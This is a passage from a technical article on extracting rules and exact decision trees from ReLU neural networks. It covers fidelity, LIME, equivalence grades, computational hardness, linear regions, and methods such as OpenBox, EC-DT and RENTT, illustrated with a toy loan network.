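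Divide a slanted edge into n equal pieces, each 1/(4n) wide and 1/(4n) high. Within the height of one piece, the rule uses a single cut-off for x1, and the best choice is the middle of the piece. The cut-off then crosses the edge halfway along, leaving two small triangles where the rule and the network disagree. The two shorter sides of each triangle are 1/(8n) long, so:

area of one triangle = ½ × (1/(8n))² = 1/(128n²)

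disagreement along one edge = n × 2 × 1/(128n²) = 1/(64n)

disagreement along both edges = 2 × 1/(64n) = 1/(32n)

With applicants spread evenly over the square, the single test x1 ≥ 0.75 has a fidelity of 93.75%. One step per edge raises this to 96.9%, and ten steps per edge raise it to 99.7%. Reducing disagreement to one in a million requires 31,250 steps per edge, or 62,501 rules in total, with one rule per step and one for the vertical part.

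Uneven steps reduce the error slightly, but no finite number of them eliminates it. Any finite set of thresholds divides the square into rectangles, and the rules give a single answer throughout each one. The slanted edge must pass through the inside of at least one rectangle, where the network gives both answers.

The number of boxes needed to approximate a slanted border rises quickly with the number of inputs the border depends on. With d inputs, halving the disagreement between the border and a regular staircase of boxes takes about 2^(d − 1) times as many boxes, which is twice as many for two inputs and 512 times as many for ten.

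Changing the rule language to allow oblique tests removes the loss. Three conditions then describe the loan network's decisions exactly: accept if x1 ≥ 0.75, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, or x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5.

Converting rules into a network is easier than extracting rules from one. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets people read and rewrite the rules behind a network. To show the rules, the system fits a tree of single-input thresholds to the network's answers, a step the paper describes as approximate. When a user edits the tree, the system can convert it exactly into a network, because a unit that switches sharply from off to on can reproduce any threshold. To train the network further, the system replaces these sharp switches with smooth curves, which blurs the thresholds slightly.

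A large enough decision tree can always match a network with yes-or-no inputs, so the difficulty is the size of the tree. The promoter networks gave weight to many of their 57 inputs, and TREPAN's fidelity barely improved as its trees grew towards 31 tests.

### Fits that hold only nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one decision at a time. It creates many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model g to the network f by minimising

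Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, and w(z) is the weight of each copy. The coefficients of g serve as the explanation, since they estimate how much each input raises or lowers the output near that point. LIME usually keeps only a few inputs in the linear model to make the explanation short, which adds some error of its own.

An applicant to the loan network has x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5. If only x2 varies, the score falls from 0.1 at x2 = 0 to −0.3 at x2 = 0.4, stays there until x2 = 0.6, and climbs back to 0.1 at x2 = 1. A linear fit to equally weighted copies of the applicant, spread evenly over the full range of x2, is a flat line at −0.14. The zero coefficient makes x2 look irrelevant, although the decision changes twice over the range. Adding more evenly spread copies would not change this result.

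If the copies stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the flat line is exact. For an applicant with x2 = 0.1, copies between 0 and 0.2 also give an exact fit, with a coefficient of −1. In general, a linear fit to a ReLU network's numerical output is exact when all the copies lie in the same linear region, and it can be wrong when they span more than one.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures how this loss grows with network depth. It compares the R² of three kinds of local model on five datasets: LIME's linear model, a tree with single-input thresholds, and a tree with gradual splits. The linear model's R² fell fastest as the networks became deeper. The threshold tree's R² levelled off or declined once the networks had two or three layers, and the gradual tree's held up best. The paper concludes that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate the decision boundaries of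 deep networks. This is too strong for ReLU networks, because a small enough neighbourhood usually lies within one linear region, although an explanation that covers only a tiny neighbourhood may be of little use.

### Errors that accumulate across layers

A method that approximates each layer separately can give the wrong output even when every approximation is close. In the loan network, an applicant with x1 = 0.74 and x2 = 0.5 gives both hidden units a value of 0.24. The score is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.5 = −0.02, so the network rejects the applicant. If an extracted model overestimates each hidden value by 0.01, its score is 0 and it accepts the applicant.

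Depth magnifies the problem. Suppose every unit in a deeper ReLU network adds up two units from the previous layer, each with a weight of 1, and extraction adds an error of up to 0.01 at every unit. The errors from the two incoming units can add together before the new one arrives, so the largest possible error after k layers is

0.01 × (2^k − 1)

The worst-case error is 0.03 after two layers, 0.31 after five and 10.23 after ten, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. After five layers, the error could flip any decision whose score is within 0.31 of the threshold.

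Errors also accumulate when each unit is replaced by an on-or-off rule. If a layer has 128 units and each unit's rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all 128 are right on only about 28% of inputs (0.99^128). Many of the mistakes would not change the final answer, but the next layer's rules would usually start from at least one wrong value.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez kept errors from accumulating across layers in their measurements by calculating each layer's inputs with the original network. Their agreement figures therefore describe single layers, and a complete set of rules from the image to the final answer could do considerably worse. TREPAN doesn't accumulate errors across layers because it fits one tree to the network's final answers.

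### Fidelity figures from 2025 and 2026

The fidelity reported for recent methods, including the earlier rules for graph nodes, is often similar to or higher than TREPAN's, although the data and networks differ. *Bern2Edge*, which extracts rules from networks with polynomial activation functions, reports 91.8% on a dataset of telescope signals, higher than the published method it is compared with. More computation would do little to raise the R² of Eshbaugh's 2025 linear surrogates, because least squares already finds the best linear fit to the data.

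Other recent papers report only accuracy, which leaves fidelity uncertain. Across the five networks in *xDNN(ASP)*, the extracted rules were 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the network, and the paper treats this small gap as a sign of high fidelity. But given the two accuracies for its best network, fidelity on the same examples could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%. It would be 90.3% if the network and the rules were never both wrong on the same example.

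*Bern2Edge* also shows how incomplete coverage can make a set of rules look better than it is. On census data, its rules were 84.5% to 87.2% accurate on the examples they covered, while the networks were about 84.5% accurate on all test examples. The paper concludes that the rules are at least as good as the network on the covered examples, but those examples may be easier. A fair comparison would test the network on the covered examples too.

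*NeuroRule* (2026) uses repeated variation and selection to evolve sets of rules that imitate a network. On three clinical datasets, the rules' accuracy usually levelled off slightly below the network's. The paper suggests that such short rules can't capture everything the network has learned, but the plateau could also mean the search had stalled. On data unlike the training examples, the rules were more accurate than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on some of that data.

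## What exact equivalence means and what it costs

An extracted model can match its target network exactly in four senses, each stricter than the one before. The weakest is agreement on a finite data set, which is all that a fidelity of 100% on test examples establishes. Decision equivalence requires the same decision on every possible input. Functional equivalence requires the same numerical output on every possible input, and the strictest grade requires the same internal steps as well. The loan network has a description at each grade:

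| Grade | What has to match | A description that reaches this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a data set | The decisions on the listed inputs | Accept if x1 ≥ 0.75 (provided no applicant in the data falls in the two triangles where this rule goes wrong) |
| Decision equivalence | Every decision | Accept if x1 ≥ 0.75, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 or x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 |
| Functional equivalence | Every score | The score is the largest of −0.5, x1 + x2 − 1.5, x1 − x2 − 0.5 and 2·x1 − 1.5 |
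| Same internal steps | Every score and every hidden value | Take the amount by which x1 + x2 exceeds 1, add the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and subtract 0.5 |

The third description works because a ReLU returns the larger of 0 and its input. Adding two ReLUs therefore gives the same result as computing the sum for all four combinations of "on" and "off" and keeping the largest. The description gives the right score for every applicant without calculating the value of any hidden unit. Three conditions are enough for the decisions because the largest of the four numbers is at least 0 exactly when at least one of them is. One of the four is always −0.5, so only the other three need checking.

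Which grade someone needs depends on what they use the network for. If the lender only accepts or refuses applications, decision equivalence is enough, and a model that doubled every score would also work. A lender who sets interest rates from the score needs functional equivalence. The strictest grade matters when the reasoning counts as much as the result. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives legal cases as an example.

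### What rounding does to each grade

These definitions assume exact arithmetic, as do most proofs about them, including those in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025), but real computers round. For an applicant with x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, the exact score is 0, so the loan network accepts. A computer that uses standard 64-bit numbers stores 0.7 slightly too low and 0.2 slightly too high. It calculates the difference as 0.49999999999999994 instead of 0.5, so the network refuses.

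The extracted condition x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 produces the same error, so it still matches the network. But if someone rewrites it in the algebraically equivalent form x1 ≥ x2 + 0.5, the computer accepts the applicant, because it rounds 0.2 + 0.5 to exactly the number it has stored for 0.7.

Rounding has little effect on agreement on a data set, since that grade only covers the answers the two programs actually gave, though they might give different ones on another machine. Decision equivalence can fail for inputs on the border between two decisions or extremely close to it. An analyst can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to inputs whose score is further from the threshold than the largest possible rounding error. Rounding affects functional equivalence most, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the output for almost any input, so in practice the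 claim needs a tolerance. Only the strictest grade is unaffected, because a model that performs the same operations in the same order and number format also rounds in the same way.

Finite precision also makes the number of possible inputs finite. If each of the loan network's two inputs had 256 possible values, like a pixel in an ordinary greyscale image, there would be 65,536 possible applicants, and a computer could quickly check them all. But there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which is far too many to check.

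Passing random tests doesn't show that two networks are exactly equivalent. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) studies how attackers can copy a network by querying it. It shows that a two-layer network of width 3k can output zero on all but a fraction p^(−k) of its inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. In the worst case, finding the exceptions takes about p^k queries. With a width of 30 and 256 values per coordinate, that is about 10^24 queries. A model that always outputs zero would pass almost any random test against such a network without being equivalent to it.

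### Lookup tables and perfect copies

Even the stricter grades don't guarantee an explanation. Exact rules exist for any network with discrete inputs, but they may be no more than a list of cases. Odense constructs them by recording the output for every configuration of the network, "effectively turning the network into a giant lookup table". A reader could understand any single entry but would learn little from a table with a billion of them.

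In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler start from the same kind of table for networks with yes-or-no inputs and try to shorten it without losing anything. Their procedure goes through the rows in order, starting with those that have the fewest inputs on, and adds a rule only if no earlier rule covers the case. Suppose a unit fires when at least two of its three inputs are on. It then fires in four rows of the table. The procedure writes one rule for each pair of inputs and skips the row in which all three are on, since those rules cover it.

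They prove that this gives the one shortest set of rules for any network in which switching an input on never switches an output off. For other networks, the rules need the word "not", and there may be several shortest sets. For example, a network that outputs yes unless its three inputs x, y and z are all the same can be described as "x and not y, or y and not z, or z and not x" or as "y and not x, or z and not y, or x and not z". Both descriptions are exact and equally short, but a reader might draw different conclusions from them. The procedure usually has to visit every possible combination of inputs, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

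A perfect copy of the network meets all four grades and is even less helpful. Anyone with the weights file can make one without understanding the network any better. Jagielski and colleagues show that for some two-layer ReLU networks, an outsider can get close to a perfect copy using only queries. Their attack uses the network's high-precision outputs to reconstruct weights that give a functionally equivalent network. The attackers they consider want to steal the model or prepare further attacks on it, so they don't need a readable result.

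The reconstructed weights may differ from the original ones, because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. In the loan network, 0.5·ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2) always equals ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so doubling the first unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the output. Reordering the units or adding one that never contributes to the output doesn't change it either. The attacker's copy would have a fidelity of 100% on every distribution of inputs, but an auditor who received it would still have a set of unreadable weights.

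Exact extraction helps explain a network only if the rules are in a language people can read and the result is short enough for them to read. Odense treats the existence of a short exact description as a property of the network itself, so a better algorithm can't find one for a network that has none.

### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm studies how hard it is to check whether a network always obeys a given rule of the form "if the input meets condition φ, the output meets condition ψ". For the loan network, one such rule is "if x1 is at least 0.75, the score is at least 0". The conditions can use thresholds on single values, weighted sums or M-of-N counts. Wurm proves that the check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and all these kinds of rule.

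A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here "no" means that the rule fails for some input, and the proof consists mainly of that input's activation pattern. Once the pattern is known, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so a computer can check that a failing input exists by solving a system of linear inequalities, which it can do efficiently. Finding the right pattern is hard because there may be exponentially many candidates.

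"Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as anything in co-NP. Wurm shows this with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", as in "a or b or not c". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Wurm converts any such formula into a ReLU network:

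1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. For each input x, the network calculates clip(2x − 1), which stands for "true", and clip(1 − 2x), which stands for "false". Clipping turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and a few ReLUs are enough to do it. At most one of the two values is positive.
3. For each clause, the network adds up the values of the clause's three parts and clips the sum.
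4. If there are q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". For example, a formula might have the two clauses "a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or not c". With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both clauses have the value 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the rule fails. This input also solves the formula, with a true and b and c false. If a formula has no solution, at least one clause has the value 0 for every input. The q clauses then add up to at most q − 1, so the output is 0 and the rule holds.

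The network is only a few times larger than the formula, so a fast method for checking rules would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and the thousands of other problems known to be equivalent to it.

The same construction shows that the shortest exact set of rules is hard to find. Suppose the network accepts an input when its output reaches 1. If the formula has no solution, the network refuses every input, and the shortest exact description is "always refuse". If the formula has a solution, the network accepts some input, so that description is wrong. A fast method for finding the shortest exact rules would therefore solve 3-SAT too. Golea published hardness results for rule extraction in 1996. Zhou reports them as showing that extracting rules is in many cases NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT), and so is learning rules directly from the data.

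Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with full access to both sets of weights. They construct two networks whose outputs differ only on inputs that solve a subset-sum problem, in which the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Finding a difference between the networks therefore requires solving that problem.

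Explaining a single decision can also be hard. One way to explain a positive answer is to find the fewest "yes" values in the input that still produce it when everything else is set to "no". *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that finding this smallest set is NP-hard for networks with yes-or-no inputs and for decision lists, which are chains of "if … else if …" rules. So some simple questions about a network may remain hard to answer even after someone has translated it exactly into readable rules.

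### What the hardness results assume

These results show that a fast algorithm for every case would imply P = NP, meaning a computer could solve 3-SAT and all problems like it in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that P = NP, but nobody has settled the question, so the results don't prove that fast algorithms are impossible. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

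Researchers often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Wurm's network has one input per variable, so the hypothesis would have implied that the time to check a rule also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

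OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of roughly

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

so the exponent grows a little more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support, including the one for checking rules. Such a bound could still be true, but it would need a different argument. The results of Wurm, Golea and Jagielski and colleagues stand, because they never used the hypothesis.

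The refutation makes no practical difference to anyone checking rules today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods that practical solvers use now. The hardness results also concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to check than the networks in the proofs.

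### Why ordinary rules cannot fix a numerical output

Ideally, a set of rules should be exhaustive as well as true of the network. Wurm calls a set exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. The single rule "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" is not exhaustive, because both the ReLU function and a function that is 0 everywhere obey it. Wurm's Theorem 4 shows that a finite set of threshold, oblique or M-of-N rules can fix a ReLU network's output for every input only if that output is always the same.

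The loan network shows why. A fairly precise rule for it is "if x1 is between 0.8 and 0.81 and x2 is between 0.5 and 0.51, the score is between 0.1 and 0.12". The rule is true, since the score in this box is 2·x1 − 1.5. Suppose an altered network first raises x1 by half the distance to the nearest side of the box, but only for applicants inside the box. At the centre, x1 goes from 0.805 to 0.8075 and the score from 0.11 to 0.115. The rule also holds for the altered network, which computes a different function. Smaller boxes would narrow the range of permitted scores but never reduce it to a single number throughout a box.

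The general proof follows the same plan. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and a finite set of rules divides the inputs into finitely many pieces. So unless the output is constant, some small box lies within a single linear region where the output varies, and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere in the box. Wurm alters the network inside this box as above, and shows that ReLU units can carry out the alteration. Inside the box, the altered network gives only outputs that the original also gives somewhere in the box. The rules hold for the original there, so they also hold for the altered network and don't distinguish the two.

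The argument works only for rules whose conclusions mention the output alone. A rule such as "if x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2, the score is 2·x1 − 1.5" gives the output as a function of the input. The altered network breaks this rule because it gives 0.115 at the centre of the box, where the formula gives 0.11. The loan network's four-row table consists of such rules, so it determines every score even though it is finite.

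Rules that describe only decisions can be exact because decisions don't vary gradually. If the network accepts every applicant in a box, "accept" fully specifies its decisions there. Oblique conditions can follow the border between acceptance and refusal, so finitely many of them can achieve decision equivalence with a ReLU network, even though they can't determine its scores.

Finite precision offers a third way to achieve exact equivalence, at least formally. If a network has finitely many possible inputs, one rule per input can specify every output, but the resulting rule set is again a lookup table.

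Wurm also considers monotonicity rules, such as "raising x1 never lowers the score". These compare two inputs, so the proof about boxes doesn't cover them. Monotonicity rules alone can't determine a network, because every constant function satisfies all of them. Whether combining them with ordinary rules could determine one is an open question.

### How many linear regions a network has

You can make a table of linear regions like the loan network's for any ReLU network. The table's length depends on the number of regions, which can be far below the number of conceivable activation patterns.

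With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line. One line divides the plane into two parts. A second line can cross the first once, which adds two more parts, and in general the nth line adds at most n. Thirty units therefore give at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 466

regions, although thirty units have 2^30 conceivable patterns, more than a billion. With d inputs and n units, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). It rises steeply with the number of inputs, and once there are as many inputs as units, every pattern can occur.

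Further layers multiply the count. Within one region of the first layer, each unit in the second layer again switches along a straight line, so 30 more units can cut each of the 466 regions into at most 466 pieces. This gives an upper bound of 466^L for L layers of 30 units:

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Upper bound on regions | Conceivable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 30 units | 2 | 466 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
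| One layer of 30 units | 10 | 53,009,102 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| Two layers of 30 units | 2 | 217,156 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Ten layers of 30 units | 2 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^90 |

The bounds for deep networks may be much too high for a given network, but exponential growth with depth really can happen. Take a single input between 0 and 1 and the function

fold(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. Ten layers of two units each can apply it ten times, producing 512 peaks made of 1,024 straight pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces.

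If this network accepts whenever its output is at least 0.5, the accepted inputs form 512 separate intervals, and a flat list of rules needs one rule for each. The description "fold ten times, then compare with 0.5" is also exact, but it fits on one line because it follows the network's internal steps. The number of regions therefore affects the length of an exact description much more in some rule languages than in others.

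The number of regions can also overstate the difficulty, because neighbouring regions often share a decision. One rule may be enough to cover a thousand regions in which the network refuses everyone. But an algorithm that enumerates regions has to find them before it can merge them, and it can't rely on test data to find them all, because 10,000 test inputs fall in at most 10,000 regions.

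## Exact decision trees from piecewise-linear networks

A decision tree can organise all the linear regions of a ReLU network. Each internal node tests whether one hidden unit is on, each path from the root to a leaf corresponds to one activation pattern, and each leaf holds the network's linear formula for that pattern. The complete tree gives the same score as the network on every input. The construction works for any activation function made of straight pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

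### From weight matrices to a tree

Write the first hidden layer's weights as a matrix W1 and its constants as a vector b1. For an input x, the units in this layer compute the sums

z1 = W1·x + b1

Applying the ReLUs is the same as multiplying z1 by a matrix D1 that has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The second layer therefore computes

z2 = W2·D1·z1 + b2 = (W2·D1·W1)·x + (W2·D1·b1 + b2)

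Once we know which first-layer units are on, D1 is fixed and so is everything in brackets. Whether a second-layer unit is on then depends on a weighted sum of the original inputs, so this check is an oblique test. Repeating the substitution gives oblique tests for every later layer and a linear formula for the output.

In the loan network, W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the constants are −1 and 0, and the output adds the two hidden values and subtracts 0.5. If both units are on, the coefficients are (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) and the constant is −1 + 0 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the score is 2·x1 − 1.5. If only the first unit is on, the second row drops out and the score is x1 + x2 − 1.5. The full tree is:

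- Is x1 + x2 above 1?
  - Yes. Is x1 above x2?
    - Yes: accept if x1 ≥ 0.75.
    - No: accept if x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5.
  - No. Is x1 above x2?
    - Yes: accept if x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5.
    - No: always refuse.

For an applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. The difference of 0.6 is at least 0.5, so the tree accepts the applicant, as the network does.

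Both branches use the same second test because the two units are in the same layer. A unit in a later layer gives a different test on each branch. Suppose we add a unit that turns on when the first hidden value exceeds the second by more than 0.1. If both first-layer units are on, the difference is (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − 1, so the test is x2 > 0.55. If only the first is on, the test is x1 + x2 > 1.1. If the first is off, the difference is never positive, so the added unit never turns on. The larger tree has six reachable leaves instead of eight. A program can find the unreachable leaves by checking whether the conditions along a path contradict each other.

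*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) includes a theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has a functionally equivalent tree of this kind, meaning one with the same numerical output for every real-valued input. If each leaf's formula is replaced with "accept if the score is at least 0", as in the loan tree above, the tree and the network are only decision equivalent.

The conversion needs only small changes for other architectures. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, is a weight matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a group, so the tree must compare the values in pairs, which takes up to six comparisons for a group of four. A recurrent network reuses its layers at each time step, so its tree needs one level per unit per step.

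### OpenBox and the regions that data reach

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which lists regions without arranging them in a tree. OpenBox runs each training example through the network and records the activation pattern. If the pattern is new, it computes the region's linear formula and the inequalities that define its borders. The running time is proportional to the number of training examples and does not depend on the number of possible patterns.

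One of Chu and colleagues' networks had two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allows about 4.2 million activation patterns, but its 20,000 training points reached only 266. Two other networks, with ten hidden units each, were trained to distinguish between two kinds of clothing in small greyscale images. Their 8,000 training images reached 78 and 23 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. Chu and colleagues attribute the low counts to correlations between units in different layers. But the counts also depend on the data, and new images could reach other patterns.

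A single region can cover nearly all the data. Chu and colleagues trained one version of the coat-and-pullover network with its weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. Of its 8,000 training images, 7,874 (98.4%) fell in the same region, so one linear formula describes exactly what the network does with those 7,874 images.

On 600 sampled test images per pair, OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities. LIME's estimates differed widely from them on coats and pullovers, and some fell outside 0 to 1. OpenBox also gave identical explanations for an image and its nearest neighbour about half the time, because the two shared a region. When similar images lie on opposite sides of a border between regions, the formula changes abruptly, although the network's output does not.

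### EC-DT and Extended C-Net

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* describes an algorithm called EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree) that grows the whole tree. EC-DT adds one level for each hidden unit and then deletes paths with contradictory conditions.

The paper also presents an approximate method, Extended C-Net, which handles all but the last hidden layer exactly. It records the last hidden layer's values for a set of inputs and trains an ordinary tree learner, C5, to predict the class from thresholds on those values. It then rewrites each threshold in terms of the original inputs. For the loan network, the threshold "the first hidden value is at least 0.5" becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, which matches the upper slanted edge exactly. The vertical edge at x1 = 0.75 depends on the sum of the two hidden values, so thresholds on each value separately can only approximate it with a zigzag of slanted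 steps.

The paper compares both methods with C5 trained directly on inputs and outputs, using networks with two hidden layers of five units. These are the average fidelity and number of rules for six of its 20 problems:

| Problem | C5 | Extended C-Net | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on either side of a curve | 97.5%, 39 rules | 98.6%, 11 rules | 100%, 13 rules |
| Skin colours | 91.9%, 48 rules | 92.6%, 8 rules | 100%, 29 rules |
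| Forged banknotes | 98.9%, 12 rules | 99.8%, 4 rules | 100%, 46 rules |
| Balance scale | 84.6%, 19 rules | 97.5%, 9 rules | 100%, 20 rules |
| Particle collisions | 84.9%, 86 rules | 86.8%, 43 rules | 100%, 110 rules |
| Driving simulated sheep | 92.7%, 1,098 rules | 98.3%, 347 rules | 100%, 282 rules |

EC-DT reached 100% on all 20 problems. Extended C-Net came close to that on most problems, but not on particle collisions or skin colours, and it usually needed fewer rules. On the sheep problem, the exact tree was also the smallest, because C5 had to approximate many slanted borders with single-input thresholds.

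The 100% figures come from test inputs, or from randomly sampled states for the sheep problems. The researchers also pruned the trees with a statistical method borrowed from C5. This pruning can remove branches that matter for inputs outside the sample, so only the unpruned trees are guaranteed to be equivalent to the network.

The unpruned construction quickly becomes too slow as the network grows. EC-DT took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for one with 20, and about 24 days for one with 30. Each extra ten units multiplied the time by roughly 1,000, as expected if every unit doubles the number of paths. Extracting only the rule that applies to a given input took 0.0035 seconds on average.

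Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extended the construction to convolutional networks and to skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Aytekin claims that the equivalence makes networks "interpretable by design", but also calculates that a network with 64 filters would give a tree with at least 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) branches. Simplification helps in very small cases. A network trained to compute y = x² gave a tree with 16 leaves, which Aytekin reduced to five.

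### RENTT's partial trees

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of this cost by building only the branches that data reach, much as OpenBox does for its list of regions. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), works in four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record which units are on.
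2. For each layer, list the distinct patterns that occur up to that point.
3. For each of these patterns, multiply the weight matrices once and add a node with the resulting tests.
4. At the last layer, store the linear formula as a leaf.

The tree can't have more leaves than there are training inputs, however large the network is. Iris, one of the three datasets in the speed tests, describes only 150 flowers, so a tree for it can have at most 150 leaves.

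Monke and colleagues measured runtime and memory for networks of different sizes and fitted curves of the form a·x^b, where x is the number of hidden units. They then extended the curves to 10,000 units:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime exponent b | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Memory exponent b | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Estimated runtime at 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | about 10^57 seconds |
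| Estimated memory at 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | over 10^23 GB |

Doubling the number of hidden units therefore multiplies RENTT's runtime by about 2.5 to 2.8. The test machine had 96 GB of memory, so Monke and colleagues could not check the upper estimate of 630 GB.

The runtime estimates for EC-DT at 10,000 units are much too low. If runtime doubles with each added unit, a power law with an exponent of 19 fits the curve at around 27 units, but the required exponent keeps rising as the network grows. The comparison with RENTT is also uneven, because EC-DT builds branches for every conceivable activation pattern, while RENTT builds them only for patterns that occur in the data.

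RENTT's tree matches the network exactly in every region that contains a data point, including on new inputs there. Each path is a sound rule, meaning that the network's output agrees with it for every input that matches. But the paths don't form a complete rule set, because some inputs may match none of them. Suppose a lender's past applicants all had x1 below 0.5. Both hidden units are on only when x1 is above 0.5, so RENTT would leave out the leaf "accept if x1 ≥ 0.75". A new applicant with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.5 would reach a missing branch.

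This failure is at least visible, because RENTT's tree gives this applicant no answer, whereas a fitted tree such as TREPAN's gives every applicant one, even if it is wrong. A program can then add the missing branch if it has the original network's weights. Monke and colleagues also suggest removing only the patterns that no input can produce. This would make the tree exact everywhere but take much more time and memory.

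### Comparing leaf formulas with LIME and SHAP

The leaf formulas can also be used to check methods that estimate how much each input matters. Monke and colleagues distinguish an input's effect from its contribution. The effect is the input's coefficient in the leaf formula, which is how much the score changes when the input rises by one unit. The contribution is the coefficient multiplied by the input's value. For the loan applicant with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.5, the score is 2·x1 − 1.5 = 0.1. The effect of x1 is 2 and its contribution is 1.6, and both are zero for x2.

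Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with LIME and with SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs. They began with simple functions that a small network can learn almost perfectly, so the true effects are known. For y = |x|, RENTT recovered the correct effects of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones.

SHAP's values for this function differed from RENTT's contributions by a constant 0.5, because RENTT starts from the leaf formula's constant, 0, and SHAP starts from the average output, 0.5. At x = 0.2, RENTT's contribution is 0.2 and SHAP's is −0.3, and adding each method's starting point gives the correct output of 0.2. LIME's values differed from RENTT's by between 0.1 and 0.78 on nearly all inputs, partly because LIME also uses a different starting point. LIME's values formed plateaus whose shape depended on its settings.

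The second function was y = 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3 (the paper's discussion gives the last coefficient as 0.01). RENTT recovered x1's effect of 4. SHAP again agreed with RENTT's contributions apart from the starting point, and LIME's typical difference from RENTT was between 0.11 and 0.34.

Shapley Effects and SAGE both score each input over the whole dataset. Shapley Effects assigned 0.057 to x1 and 0.0034 to x2, and SAGE assigned 0.054 and 0.0027. Monke and colleagues conclude that both methods underestimate the inputs' influence and exaggerate the share of x1. But Shapley Effects measures how much of the output's variance comes from each input, which depends on the square of the input's coefficient. If x1 and x2 vary equally, x1 should score 4² = 16 times as high as x2, and the measured ratio is about 17. The Shapley Effects scores are therefore roughly correct under a different definition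 of importance.

The same dispute affects the results on real data. On datasets with numerical outputs, RENTT and the methods that explain single predictions differed on average by 153% to 549% of the typical importance value. For classification, the average difference ranged from about 1,700% to 10,400%. Monke and colleagues treat RENTT's values as the ground truth and see these gaps as failures of the other methods. However, they kept the different starting points in the comparison and acknowledge that the comparison may favour one interpretation of importance. In classification, RENTT also explains the score before the network converts it into a probability, while LIME and SHAP usually explain the probability, so some of the gap may reflect different scales.

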